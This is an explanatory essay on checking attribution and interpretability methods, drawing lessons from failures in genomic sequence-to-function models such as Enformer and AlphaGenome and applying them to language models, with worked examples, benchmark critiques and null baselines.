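# Checking attributions in language models: what interpretation failures in genomics teach

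## What an attribution claims, in a genomic model and in a language model

An attribution is a score that assigns part of a neural network's output to one piece of its input, or to one component inside it. If a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", an attribution method might give most of the credit to the word "Colosseum". Researchers compute such scores because they can't read what a network relies on directly from its parameters, which often number in the billions. But a method returns scores for any network on any input, and researchers can't tell from how plausible the scores look whether they describe what the network does.

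Genomicists ran into this problem early, when they trained networks to predict laboratory measurements from DNA and used attributions to learn which stretches of DNA mattered. Some of these networks predicted very well, but their attributions reflected quirks of the measuring technique or simply the mix of letters in the sequence. Genomicists developed checks in response, and people who study language models now need similar ones. How many of the genomic checks they can borrow depends on what they take an attribution to mean.

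### Regulatory DNA and the models that predict it

DNA is a string written in four letters, or bases: A, C, G and T. Only a small part of the human genome encodes proteins, and more than 98% of observed human genetic variation lies outside that part (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). Some of the remaining DNA is regulatory, meaning it helps determine when and in which cells a gene is active. Much of this regulation is carried out by proteins that attach to DNA, called transcription factors. Humans have an estimated 1,600 of them. Many recognise a motif, a short pattern of bases, which biologists usually write as a table of how strongly the protein prefers each base at each position.

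The catalogue of motifs is still growing. Jolma, Laverty and colleagues (2026), in *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity*, ran more than 4,000 experiments on 332 poorly understood candidate factors and obtained motifs for 177. The presence of a motif also doesn't prove that a protein binds there. Biologists have long disputed how much where a protein binds in a living cell depends on its own DNA preference, and how much on partner proteins and chromatin (the packaging of DNA around proteins).

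Two laboratory techniques supply much of the data. ATAC-seq measures which DNA is accessible. An enzyme called Tn5 cuts preferentially where the chromatin is open and attaches short tags that prepare the fragments for sequencing, as *A practical guide to sequencing in neuropsychiatric research* explains. ChIP-seq locates where one chosen protein binds to DNA. Researchers fix the protein to the DNA, break up the DNA, use an antibody to pull out the fragments that carry the protein, then sequence those fragments and map them back to the genome, as *Technologies for profiling the impact of genomic variants on transcription factor binding* describes. Both techniques produce a track, which is a number for each position along the genome.

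A sequence-to-function model is a neural network that takes a DNA sequence and predicts such tracks. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome (Avsec and colleagues) takes a million bases and predicts 5,930 human tracks. A biologist can use a good model of this kind as a "virtual assay" (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*) and run it on DNA that nobody has measured.

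A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. It turns each token into a vector called an embedding and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a block called an MLP transforms it at each position. The model then outputs a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Genomic models and language models both map a string to numbers, so the same attribution formulas apply to both.

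### Scoring the parts of an input

Here $f(x)$ is the one output number of interest, such as the predicted accessibility of a site or the logit for "Rome", and $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ is the input.

*In silico* mutagenesis changes one input and measures the output. For position $i$ and replacement base $b$ the score is

$$\Delta_{i,b}=f\left(x^{(i\to b)}\right)-f(x),$$

where $x^{(i\to b)}$ is the same sequence with $b$ at position $i$. A sequence of $n$ bases allows $3n$ single changes. In *CROTON*, a paper on predicting the outcome of gene editing, the scores form a grid of four bases by sixty positions. *Basset*, a paper on an early accessibility model, condenses the grid into a loss score, the largest drop that any change at a position causes, and a gain score, the largest rise. High loss scores tend to mark a working motif that a mutation can damage. The textual equivalent is to delete or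 swap one token. The method is easy to understand and slow, since every change needs another run of the network.

Gradient times input needs only one backward pass. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input, and the score is

$$A_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

For text, where $x_i$ is a whole vector, we add the products over its entries. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that this score implicitly compares the input with all zeros, because it extrapolates the gradient at the input in a straight line to zero. The extrapolation is wrong wherever the function bends. With DNA, a network will also accept a position that is half A and half C, though no such molecule exists, and Nagai and colleagues trace some of the noise in attribution maps to gradients that point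 towards these impossible sequences.

Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with an average of many. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and accumulate the slopes along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

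The scores then add up exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 calls to the network approximate the integral. The user must choose the baseline, and no choice is neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures and a zero embedding for text. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used either the background frequencies of the four bases or shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the results over the copies.

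DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, also compares the input with a reference, but it does so neuron by neuron. For each neuron $t$ it takes the difference $\Delta t=t-t^0$ between the activation on the input and on the reference, and it requires the contributions of the neurons $x_i$ that feed into $t$ to account for all of it:

$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}=\Delta t .$$

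Dividing a contribution by its own input difference gives a multiplier, $m_{\Delta x\Delta t}=C_{\Delta x\Delta t}/\Delta x$, which is a slope over a finite step. DeepLIFT passes multipliers back through the layers by a chain rule. To link an input to the output across a hidden layer, it multiplies the two multipliers on the path through each hidden neuron and adds up the products. At a nonlinear unit with one input, its Rescale rule sets $m=\Delta y/\Delta x$. One backward pass is enough to compute the scores. However, Sundararajan and colleagues show that slopes over finite steps do not in general obey the ordinary chain rule, so two networks that give identical outputs on every input can receive different DeepLIFT scores.

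### One function, several answers

A function of two inputs is enough to separate these methods. Let

$$f(a,b)=a+b-ab,$$

with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. On zeros and ones this is a logical OR: the output is 1 if either input is present. One can think of $a$ and $b$ as two copies of a motif, either of which is enough to open the chromatin.

Removing $a$ alone leaves the output at $f(0,1)=1$, as does removing $b$ alone, so mutagenesis scores both inputs at zero. Gradient times input also gives zero for both, because the slope with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, which is zero at $b=1$, and the slope with respect to $b$ is zero by symmetry. By these scores neither input matters, although removing both takes the output from 1 to 0.

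Integrated gradients moves along the line $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where the slope with respect to $a$ is $1-\alpha$, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_a=\int_0^1(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha=0.5 .$$

Input $b$ gets the same score, and the two scores add up to $f(1,1)-f(0,0)=1$. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network, $1-\max(0,\,1-a-b)$, which equals $f$ whenever each input is 0 or 1. DeepLIFT also gives each input half the credit on this network. From reference to input, $1-a-b$ falls by 2, from 1 to −1, while the unit that clips it at zero falls by 1, from 1 to 0. The multiplier is the ratio of these changes, 0.5.

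The score of 0.5 comes from sharing the credit evenly along the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. No single removal or insertion produces it, since removing $a$ from $(1,1)$ changes the output by 0 and adding $a$ to $(0,0)$ changes it by 1. A path that goes through $(1,0)$ instead gives all the credit to $a$, though the total is still 1. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates the general result that every such path keeps the axioms of the original method except possibly symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable inputs receive equal scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line guarantees symmetry. The baseline matters as much as the path. If the baseline is $(1,0)$, where the output is already 1, both inputs receive 0.

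An even split between $a$ and $b$ can hide how a function combines them, as comparing the OR with two other functions shows. The product $ab$ is a logical AND, which needs both inputs, while in $(a+b)/2$ each input contributes half independently of the other. Each row gives the score of $a$, and $b$ has the same score by symmetry.

| Function | Remove $a$ from (1,1) | Add $a$ to (0,0) | Gradient × input at (1,1) | Integrated gradients |
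|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b-ab$ (either is enough) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $ab$ (both needed) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(a+b)/2$ (independent halves) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients gives the same scores for all three functions. The calculation is correct, but one number per input cannot represent an interaction between inputs, a limit that Nagai and colleagues stress for additive attributions in general. Removal distinguishes the functions, but its scores for the AND add up to 2 when the output changed by only 1, and its scores for the OR add up to 0. Large networks contain many interactions of both kinds at once, which is one reason methods disagree on real models.

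### Scoring the parts of a network

Researchers also often attribute a language model's output to components inside the network, most commonly with activation patching. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the model is run on "The Louvre is in" and the output of one component, such as an MLP, is saved. The model is then run on "The Colosseum is in" with that MLP's output replaced by the saved one, to measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Researchers repeat this for every component of interest. The result concerns only what differs between the two prompts, here the landmark. It gives no information about components that handle English grammar, because they do the same work in both runs. Patching also has the OR problem, where corrupting one of two components has no effect because the other is enough to produce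 the output.

Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, so many researchers score features instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. A researcher labels a feature based on the texts that activate it, and can then patch or score it like any other component. These labels need caution because, as Nagai and colleagues report for genomic and protein models, individual SAE features often capture only a fragment of one biological concept or merge several.

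A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues call circuits "sparse computational subgraphs" in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize", and no other component matters. Real circuits are messier, and researchers rarely claim to have found the smallest circuit for a behaviour.

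An attribution graph is a wiring diagram for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* first builds a replacement model, in which a more interpretable component called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLPs it was trained to approximate. The graph then records the direct effect of each active feature and input token on the other features and on the output logits. The documentation of *circuit-tracer*, a software library for this work, also lists error nodes as sources; they hold what the transcoder fails to reproduce. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially) reveal" the model's steps. Other methods don't use a replacement model. For example, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* extracts circuits from one forward pass, using the signals that cause each attention head to attend where it does.

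### Dependence, mechanism and the world

People read three different claims into all of these scores. For example, a model might predict where the transcription factor SP1 binds, and an attribution might highlight a short GC-rich stretch of the input. SP1 tends to bind in regions rich in G and C.

The weakest reading of an attribution is that the model's output depends on this stretch of DNA, so changing the stretch would change the prediction. A stronger reading is that the network computes its prediction in a particular way, for example by detecting the SP1 motif. The strongest is that the SP1 protein attaches here in a living cell.

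None of these claims guarantees the next. The network might only count Gs and Cs, in which case the dependence is real but the network isn't detecting the motif. Someone who works out that the network counts letters has the mechanism right but has learned almost nothing about where SP1 binds. Even then, the highlighted stretch can overlap a true binding site, because such sites tend to lie in GC-rich DNA.

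Testing one claim can therefore leave the others untested, which is why Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, test them separately. They trained three genomic models on the binding of five transcription factors and applied five attribution methods. To test faithfulness to the model, they masked the highest-scoring bases step by step and recorded how fast the predicted probability fell. To test the match with biology, they measured how far the highest-scoring window overlapped binding sites in UniBind, a database of experimentally supported sites. On one of the models, the overlap was reasonably good for CTCF, a factor with a long, distinctive motif, with medians above 0.5 for every method. For SP1, and for TBP, which binds AT-rich DNA, the overlap was close to zero on most sequences, and the predicted probability stayed high through most of the masking. Zhou and colleagues suspect that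 the mix of bases confounds the scores. That fits the OR example. If the prediction depends on a GC-rich background, many stretches can each be enough to keep it high, and masking the top-ranked ones changes little.

Input scores also have a formal limit as evidence of mechanism. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that a good attribution method must satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output on every input get the same attributions, however differently they are built. This is sensible if the scores measure dependence. But it means that integrated gradients over the input cannot distinguish two mechanisms that compute the same function, so evidence about mechanism has to come from inside the network.

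Looking inside a network is not enough to show what it computes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a common error called "estimand/claim mismatch", in which a researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another. For example, researchers find that a simple classifier can read a concept off a network's activations, then report that the network computes that concept. The activations may contain the information without the network using it.

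### What each field wants to know

Genomicists usually want the claim about the world. Few of them care about the network for its own sake. They use it as a cheap substitute for an experiment, and its attributions are useful if they lead to true conclusions about cells. Researchers who interpret language models usually want the claim about mechanism, because the model itself is the object of study. When a model answers that the Colosseum is in Rome, they want to know how the network produces that answer, and whether it would work the same way on a prompt that nobody has tried. In a piece on Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath liken AI models to living organisms, complex systems whose mechanisms emerged without anyone programming them. In that analogy, the language model corresponds to the cell. But a genomicist debugging a model cares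 about its mechanism, and a linguist might study a language model to learn about language.

This difference determines which genomic checks transfer to language models. Checks that examine only the relation between a score and a network carry over almost unchanged. For example, one can test whether the method gives equally convincing results on a network with random weights, or whether the scores predict what happens when somebody alters the input.

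Checks against outside knowledge are harder to transfer from genomics to language models. A genomicist can compare an attribution with a catalogue of motifs compiled independently of the model under test, such as the motifs Jolma and colleagues found through experiments on proteins and DNA. Language models have no comparable catalogue of mechanisms, except where researchers have built a small model so that they know its mechanism in advance.

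Correcting a model for bias helps when an attribution is meant to support a claim about biology, but it can undermine a claim about how the model works. The enzyme Tn5 cuts some DNA sequences more readily than others, and a network trained on ATAC-seq data can learn this bias. To a genomicist, an attribution that highlights the bias is a failure, even if it describes the network accurately. But if a language model judges film reviews by their exclamation marks, a researcher studying its mechanism wants to discover that. If she trains the habit away before her analysis, she is no longer describing the original model. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated errors in the attribution method from misbehaviour in the model or artefacts of altering the data. All three are problems for a claim about the world, whereas the model's misbehaviour is part of what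 a claim about mechanism should describe.

Language-model researchers can also test their claims more easily. Testing a claim about a cell requires a laboratory experiment, and few genomic papers include one. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract the validation methods of 3,575 papers and found that 2.81% ran wet-lab experiments to confirm their interpretations. Testing a claim about a language model's mechanism requires only access to the model's internals, which lets a researcher overwrite an activation, run the network again and observe the result.

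Part of that advantage is lost when the attribution describes a substitute for the model. An attribution graph traces a replacement model that only approximates the original. Like a genomicist, anyone who relies on the graph needs separate evidence that the substitute and the real system work the same way.

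## What a high prediction score does and does not vouch for

A model may do well at predicting data it did not see in training without containing the mechanism a reader hopes to find, because a prediction score compares predictions with measurements in only one particular way. Papers that interpret a model usually begin by reporting such a score and treat a good one as justification for interpreting the model. Before using any attribution method, a reader can check which comparison produced the score and whether a predictor too simple to contain the mechanism could match it.

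### Two genes in three people

Gene expression is the amount of RNA that a cell makes from a gene. Researchers can use a model that predicts it from DNA to explain why one gene is more active than another, or why the same gene is more active in one person than in another. Medical uses often depend on the comparison between people, whose DNA differs at scattered positions called variants. A model can succeed at one task and fail at the other, as the numbers below show.

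| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A, measured | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Gene A, predicted | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Gene B, measured | 99 | 100 | 101 |
| Gene B, predicted | 101 | 100 | 99 |

The model gets the difference between the genes right and puts the people in reverse order for both. Within each gene, the correlation between prediction and measurement is −1. To pool all six values, split each one into its gene's average and the person's deviation from that average. The gene averages, 10 and 100, each lie 45 away from the overall mean of 55, so they contribute $6\times 45^2=12150$ to the sum of squares. The personal deviations contribute 4. The model has the first part right and the second part reversed, which gives

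$$r=\frac{12150-4}{12150+4}\approx 0.999 .$$

A model that ignored personal DNA and predicted 10 for everyone on gene A and 100 for everyone on gene B would have a pooled score of 0.9998, while a perfect model would score 1. Missing every difference between people would therefore lower the pooled score by only 0.0002.

The error does show up in the attributions if there is something to compare them with. Suppose one variant causes all the differences in expression, and the three people carry zero, one and two copies of it. Each copy raises expression by 1, but *in silico* mutagenesis on this model returns −1 per copy. That attribution describes the model correctly but has the wrong sign for the cell.

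### Real genes and real people

Enformer, a sequence-to-function model from 2021, predicts a gene's expression from 196,608 bases of DNA centred on the transcription start site, where the cell begins to copy the gene into RNA. Its developers trained it on the reference genome, a single standard human sequence. Sasse, Ng and colleagues gave it the DNA of 839 people and compared its predictions with gene expression in their cerebral cortex (*Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, 2023). Across 13,397 genes, predictions from the reference sequence correlated with average expression at 0.58. For each of 6,825 genes, they also correlated predictions with expression across people, and the mean correlation was 0.01. The correlation was statistically significant for 598 of these genes, and negative for 195 of the 598.

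For *DDX11*, one of the best genes, the correlation across people was 0.85, and mutagenesis showed that Enformer relied on the same variant that an independent statistical analysis had identified as the cause. A paper that reported only *DDX11* would have made a strong case for reading Enformer's attributions as biology. But for *GSTM3* the correlation was −0.49, and the variants that drove the prediction pushed it in the wrong direction.

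Sasse and colleagues then used attributions to trace the source of the wrong signs. In 85% of the 256 genes they examined, five or fewer variants dominated the predicted differences between people. They compared the sign of each of these variants' scores with the sign of its measured association with expression. In genes where Enformer predicted the differences backwards, the signs disagreed for almost all of these variants. An association can reflect a neighbouring variant inherited along with the one being tested, so a single mismatch does not prove an error, but the pattern across genes is hard to explain otherwise. Most of these variants also lay outside any coherent run of high-scoring bases, although one would expect them to lie inside such runs if the network were recognising motifs.

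Two comparisons show how little the 0.58 established. Sasse and colleagues trained a much simpler network than Enformer, with a single convolutional layer, and it reached 0.57 across genes and had the same problem with signs across people. They also tested PrediXcan, an older method that fits a separate linear model to the known variants near each gene. On 1,570 genes, its mean correlation across people was 0.26, against 0.02 for Enformer, and none of its significant predictions had the wrong sign. PrediXcan can't replace a sequence model because it can't predict the effect of a variant it has not seen, but its results show that the DNA contained information about differences between people that Enformer missed.

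*Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) reports the same result for four models, 421 people and 3,259 genes. Average rank correlations across genes were between 0.32 and 0.55, while those across people centred close to zero. The correlations across people often differed in sign between models. For *SNHG5*, three models had strong negative correlations and the fourth a positive one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the genes are not inherently hard to model, and that the effects these networks assign to variants are noisy. The models agreed better on the strength of the correlations than on their sign, which suggests that they could locate important variants without correctly predicting the direction of those variants' effects.

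All of this would have shown up in a test that scores each gene separately across people, counts predictions with the wrong sign and includes a per-gene linear model for comparison. The original benchmarks compared one part of the genome with another, so they could not have shown it.

### Retests with newer models

The newer model AlphaGenome does better than Enformer. In the preprint *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, Shen (2025) repeated the test on 300 genes in up to 50 tissues. Enformer's predictions correlated negatively with measured expression in 1,873 of 3,430 gene–tissue pairs (55%), and AlphaGenome's did in 971 (28%). For the gene *CUTALP*, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and 0.82 with AlphaGenome. Some of the remaining negatives are probably noise, because the counts include weak correlations and Shen deliberately included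 genes that are hard to predict from DNA. AlphaGenome still did worse than two older methods, a linear model and a random forest, which Shen had trained on data from individual people.

In this study, AlphaGenome and the random forest predicted expression of the gene *ABI3* about equally well, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.46, and both separated people into a high-expression group and a low-expression group. Within each group, their predictions barely agreed. Mutagenesis found the same strongest variant in both models but different weaker ones, so each model would have given a biologist a different list of variants to follow up, despite their similar scores.

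Avsec and colleagues did not test AlphaGenome on personal genomes, which they call a known weakness of such models. They did test whether it could tell variants that raise expression from variants that lower it, using variants that statistical studies had linked to changes in expression. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1, AlphaGenome scored 0.80, against 0.75 for the best earlier model. It was weaker at predicting the size of the effects. Across 17,675 such variants, predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.50 when their signs were included and only 0.10 when the signs were ignored. Most of the agreement thus came from getting the direction right, so a user who ranked variants by the size of their predicted effect would be relying on the weaker result.

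Several groups have tried training on personal genomes, among them Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*. The meaning of the resulting score depends on whether the model was tested on new people or new genes. In *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* (Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard, 2026), predictions improved for new people but not for new genes. *BEND 2.0* (2026) compared linear models trained on the DNA of 729 people at 557 genes on chromosome 22 with controls trained after whole genomes were shuffled among people of the same population. For new people at genes used in training, the correct DNA raised the correlation by 0.036 with a window of 1,000 bases and by 0.062 with 8,000. At gene regions not used in training, the gain was practically zero. *Assessing large-scale genomic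 language models in predicting personal gene expression* reports the same difference between new people and new genes for AlphaGenome and for Evo2, a language model trained on DNA.

A model can predict expression in new people at genes it was trained on by learning which letter at which position goes with high expression, without learning why. This seems to be most of what happens, since *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* found that the gains came mainly from picking out predictive variants and much less from learning general rules of regulation. However, He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025), in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, report better predictions of variant effects after training on functional data matched to personal genomes. Anyone who wants to read a model's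 attributions as general rules should still check its score on genes left out of training.

### Where the accuracy comes from

A model can score well in comparisons across genes despite sizeable errors, because expression differs so much from gene to gene. Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, found that a typical gene's expression in a human tissue lay about four-fold away from the overall average, but only about 1.5-fold away from that gene's own average across tissues. Enformer's typical error was about two-fold, which is small compared with the differences between genes but larger than the usual difference between tissues for a single gene. Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in a recent preprint, *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, found that much of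 the high correlation in recent models comes from telling genes that are switched on from genes that are switched off. The more cleanly a dataset divides into those two groups, the better the reported performance. They also found published code whose performance did not match what its developers reported.

Karollus and colleagues then tested how much of its long input Enformer uses. Some regulatory DNA, called enhancers, can act on a gene from tens of thousands of bases away, and Enformer's main advertised advantage was a window long enough to include them. The researchers masked the outer parts of the input and measured how much of the variation in expression the model could still explain. With only 1,001 bases around the start site, about 0.5% of the window, it kept about two-thirds of its explanatory power. The outermost two-thirds of the window added about 1%.

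The 2021 paper that introduced the model, *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, had given a different impression. For several genes with experimentally confirmed enhancers, its attributions highlighted enhancers more than 20,000 bases away, and the paper took this as evidence that Enformer uses biologically relevant regions. The two results are compatible, because a gradient can be clearly above zero at a distant enhancer even if that enhancer adds almost nothing to accuracy across the genome. The mistake was to conclude from the model's response to an enhancer that it predicts well because it uses enhancers.

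Some of this neglect of distant sequence is biologically reasonable, since most strong regulatory elements lie close to their genes. But Karollus and colleagues found that the outer two-thirds of the window still held about 20% of the known expression-altering variants and 25% of the confirmed enhancers. AlphaGenome detects distant enhancers better than its predecessor, but Avsec and colleagues report that it still underestimates the most distant ones. Masking part of the input and scoring the model again shows whether accuracy depends on that part. Checking whether the dependence is biologically correct requires comparing the model with experiments that silenced the enhancers.

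### Near-copies in the test set

A test set can also be too easy because it repeats the training set. In a well-known case, Whalen, Truty and Pollard (2016) introduced TargetFinder, a classifier that predicts which enhancer acts on which gene, in *Enhancer–promoter interactions are encoded by complex genomic signatures on looping chromatin*. TargetFinder used laboratory measurements at the enhancer, at the promoter (the stretch of DNA where a gene's transcription starts) and in the window of DNA between them, and it scored very well. They found that most of the signal behind this accuracy came from the window, and they drew a biological conclusion about the DNA that loops out between an enhancer and its gene.

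Many enhancer–promoter pairs lie in the same neighbourhood, so their windows overlap heavily. Cao and Fullwood (2019), in *Inflated performance measures in enhancer–promoter interaction-prediction methods*, showed that a random split puts one pair in the training set and its near-duplicate in the test set. A flexible classifier can then match the two windows and reuse the label it learned for the first pair. Performance fell sharply when training and test pairs came from different chromosomes. The attribution had correctly identified the inputs the classifier relied on most, but those inputs also leaked the labels.

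Genomics researchers now commonly split training and test data by chromosome, but this doesn't prevent all leakage between them. Nagai and colleagues point out that similar sequences occur on different chromosomes, so the test set can still contain sequences that closely resemble the training data. A stricter split groups sequences by similarity and puts each group entirely in the training set or the test set. Language model evaluations have the same problem when benchmark questions, or paraphrases of them, appear in the training text.

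### What a cheap baseline can do

Several groups have trained language models on DNA by having them predict hidden or withheld bases, hoping that the models' internal representations will contain general knowledge of gene regulation. Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*. They froze several such models and trained small predictors on their representations. For comparison, they trained the same kind of predictor directly on one-hot input, which encodes each base as a single 1 and three 0s.

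In the first task, predicting how strongly a 230-base sequence drives gene activity, the frozen representations generally did worse than one-hot input, except for those from a model that Tang and colleagues had trained themselves. A well-tuned network trained from scratch on one-hot input did best. The language models matched that network when their weights were retrained, so the negative result concerns what the frozen representations contain and does not show that pretraining is useless. In the second task, predicting where ten transcription factors bind, one-hot input was again slightly better than most of the representations.

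A small network given only the summary representation from one DNA language model predicted binding fairly well. In a control, a similar network given only how often each pair of adjacent letters occurred, without the order of the pairs, did about as well for every factor except CTCF. CTCF has a long motif, which these frequencies capture poorly. For the other factors, the first network's score is weak evidence that the representation encodes motifs, because a model that could not have represented a motif scored about as well.

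### Answering without reading the question

Language researchers had met the same problem in textual entailment, where a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For the Stanford dataset SNLI, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each type. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got about 67% right, compared with about 34% for always choosing the most common answer. Workers had tended to use words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" in contradictions, so the classifier could often predict the label from the wording of the hypothesis.

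To correct for this, Gururangan and colleagues scored full models on only the test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. One strong model's accuracy fell from about 86% on the whole test set to about 73% on those examples. Later datasets often came with a hypothesis-only score, so readers could see how much of the result depended on the premise.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that use both sentences, such as answering "follows" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Their test set, HANS, consists of sentence pairs on which such shortcuts are right half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored about 84% on a standard entailment test after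 further training for the task. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, it almost always gave the shortcut's answer. The standard test could hardly have exposed this, because such pairs are rare in the data it comes from.

A 2020 follow-up by McCoy, Min and Linzen is the closest parallel to the genomic results. They trained BERT for entailment 100 times, changing only the random seed. The 100 models scored within about one percentage point of one another on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on one type of HANS example, in which the subject and object are swapped. Like the gene-expression models that disagreed about *SNHG5*, these classifiers earned nearly the same score but behaved differently on inputs the test did not cover, so an attribution from one of them is little evidence about how the other 99 work.

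Adding HANS-like examples to the training data largely removed the failure on HANS, and other researchers trained classifiers on what a known shortcut could not explain. Larger pretrained models also did better on such tests. But a good result on HANS rules out only the shortcuts that its makers thought of.

For a researcher studying the classifier, its failure on HANS supports an attribution that highlights shared words. Anyone who claims that the classifier compares the meanings of the two sentences has to explain why it does so well without the premise, and why it answers as it does when the sentences share words but differ in meaning.

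### The text used to read a neuron

For claims about mechanism, the test set that matters most is often the one used to produce the explanation. Researchers often label neurons and SAE features by running a large collection of text through the model and looking for a theme in the sentences that activate each one most.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most strongly activated the same neurons in several different collections of text. A neuron's top sentences often shared a clear theme in one collection and a different, equally clear theme in another. Someone who used only one collection would have had a convincing label for the neuron and no sign that anything was wrong.

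"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion to two things. Each collection covers only a narrow part of the sentences that are possible in English, and BERT places similar sentences close together in its activation space. A neuron corresponds to a direction in that space. The sentences of one collection that lie furthest along the direction will probably be close together and therefore similar, so a theme appears whether or not the direction represents it. A different collection fills a different region, so a different group of similar sentences lies furthest along the same direction.

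Checking the neuron's activations on several unrelated text collections would have caught this, and it takes little work because it requires no new training. Reading sentences from the whole range of activation also helps, because a label that fits the top twenty sentences may fail on the thousands that activate the neuron moderately. OpenAI researchers did something similar in 2023, when they had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL and then predict, from the description alone, how strongly the neuron would respond to other passages. About 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Such a score still applies only to the kind of text used to compute it, and the same is true of the reconstruction scores that researchers report for sparse autoencoders.

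## What an empty explanation would score

A simple baseline shows how much of a prediction score a model could get without the mechanism of interest. Explanation scores need a baseline too. An attribution might cover 10% of a known motif, or a label for an SAE feature might correctly predict 87% of the time whether the feature is active. A reader can't judge either number without knowing what the same analysis returns on a null, a case with no relevant mechanism.

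### Choosing the null

Each null removes one thing and keeps the rest, so it tests only whether that thing matters. A researcher might train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to separate positive film reviews from negative ones. She can then shuffle the labels among the reviews and train the probe again. If the retrained probe scores just as well, the original was fitting noise.

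But a network with random weights will often pass this test, because it still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with "dreadful". If she wants to claim that the trained network learned to represent sentiment, she also has to compare it with the random one.

| Null | What it keeps | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | Lengths of the motif and the input | The attribution finds the motif better than a blind guess |
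| Shuffled sequence | The mix of letters, or of adjacent pairs | The model needs the order of the letters |
| Random network weights | The architecture and the inputs | The explanation reflects something the network learned |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the network stores about single words | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| Random feature directions | The trained network and the dictionary's size | The SAE found directions that matter to the network |
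| Shuffled labels | The activations and the probe | The activations carry information about the label |

### The chance of landing on a motif

For motif recovery, the score of a blind guess has a formula. Let the input have $W$ bases and the motif $L$. A common score takes the stretch of $L$ adjacent bases with the highest total attribution and records what fraction of the motif it covers. An attribution that ignores the sequence is equally likely to put this stretch at any of the $W-L+1$ possible positions. If the stretch starts $k$ bases to the left or right of the motif's start, the two share $L-|k|$ bases. When the motif lies at least $L-1$ bases from both ends of the input, every such offset is possible, and the overlaps add up to

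$$\sum_{k=-(L-1)}^{L-1}(L-|k|)=L^2 .$$

Dividing by the number of positions gives the average overlap in bases, and dividing again by $L$ gives the chance level as a fraction of the motif:

$$c=\frac{L}{W-L+1}.$$

In a sequence of 200 bases, this is $19/182\approx0.104$ for a motif of 19 bases and $6/195\approx0.031$ for a motif of 6. A raw score of 0.10 is therefore what a blind guess earns on the long motif, but about three times what it earns on the short one. To put scores on one scale, subtract the chance level and divide by the most that anyone could gain over it:

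$$\frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

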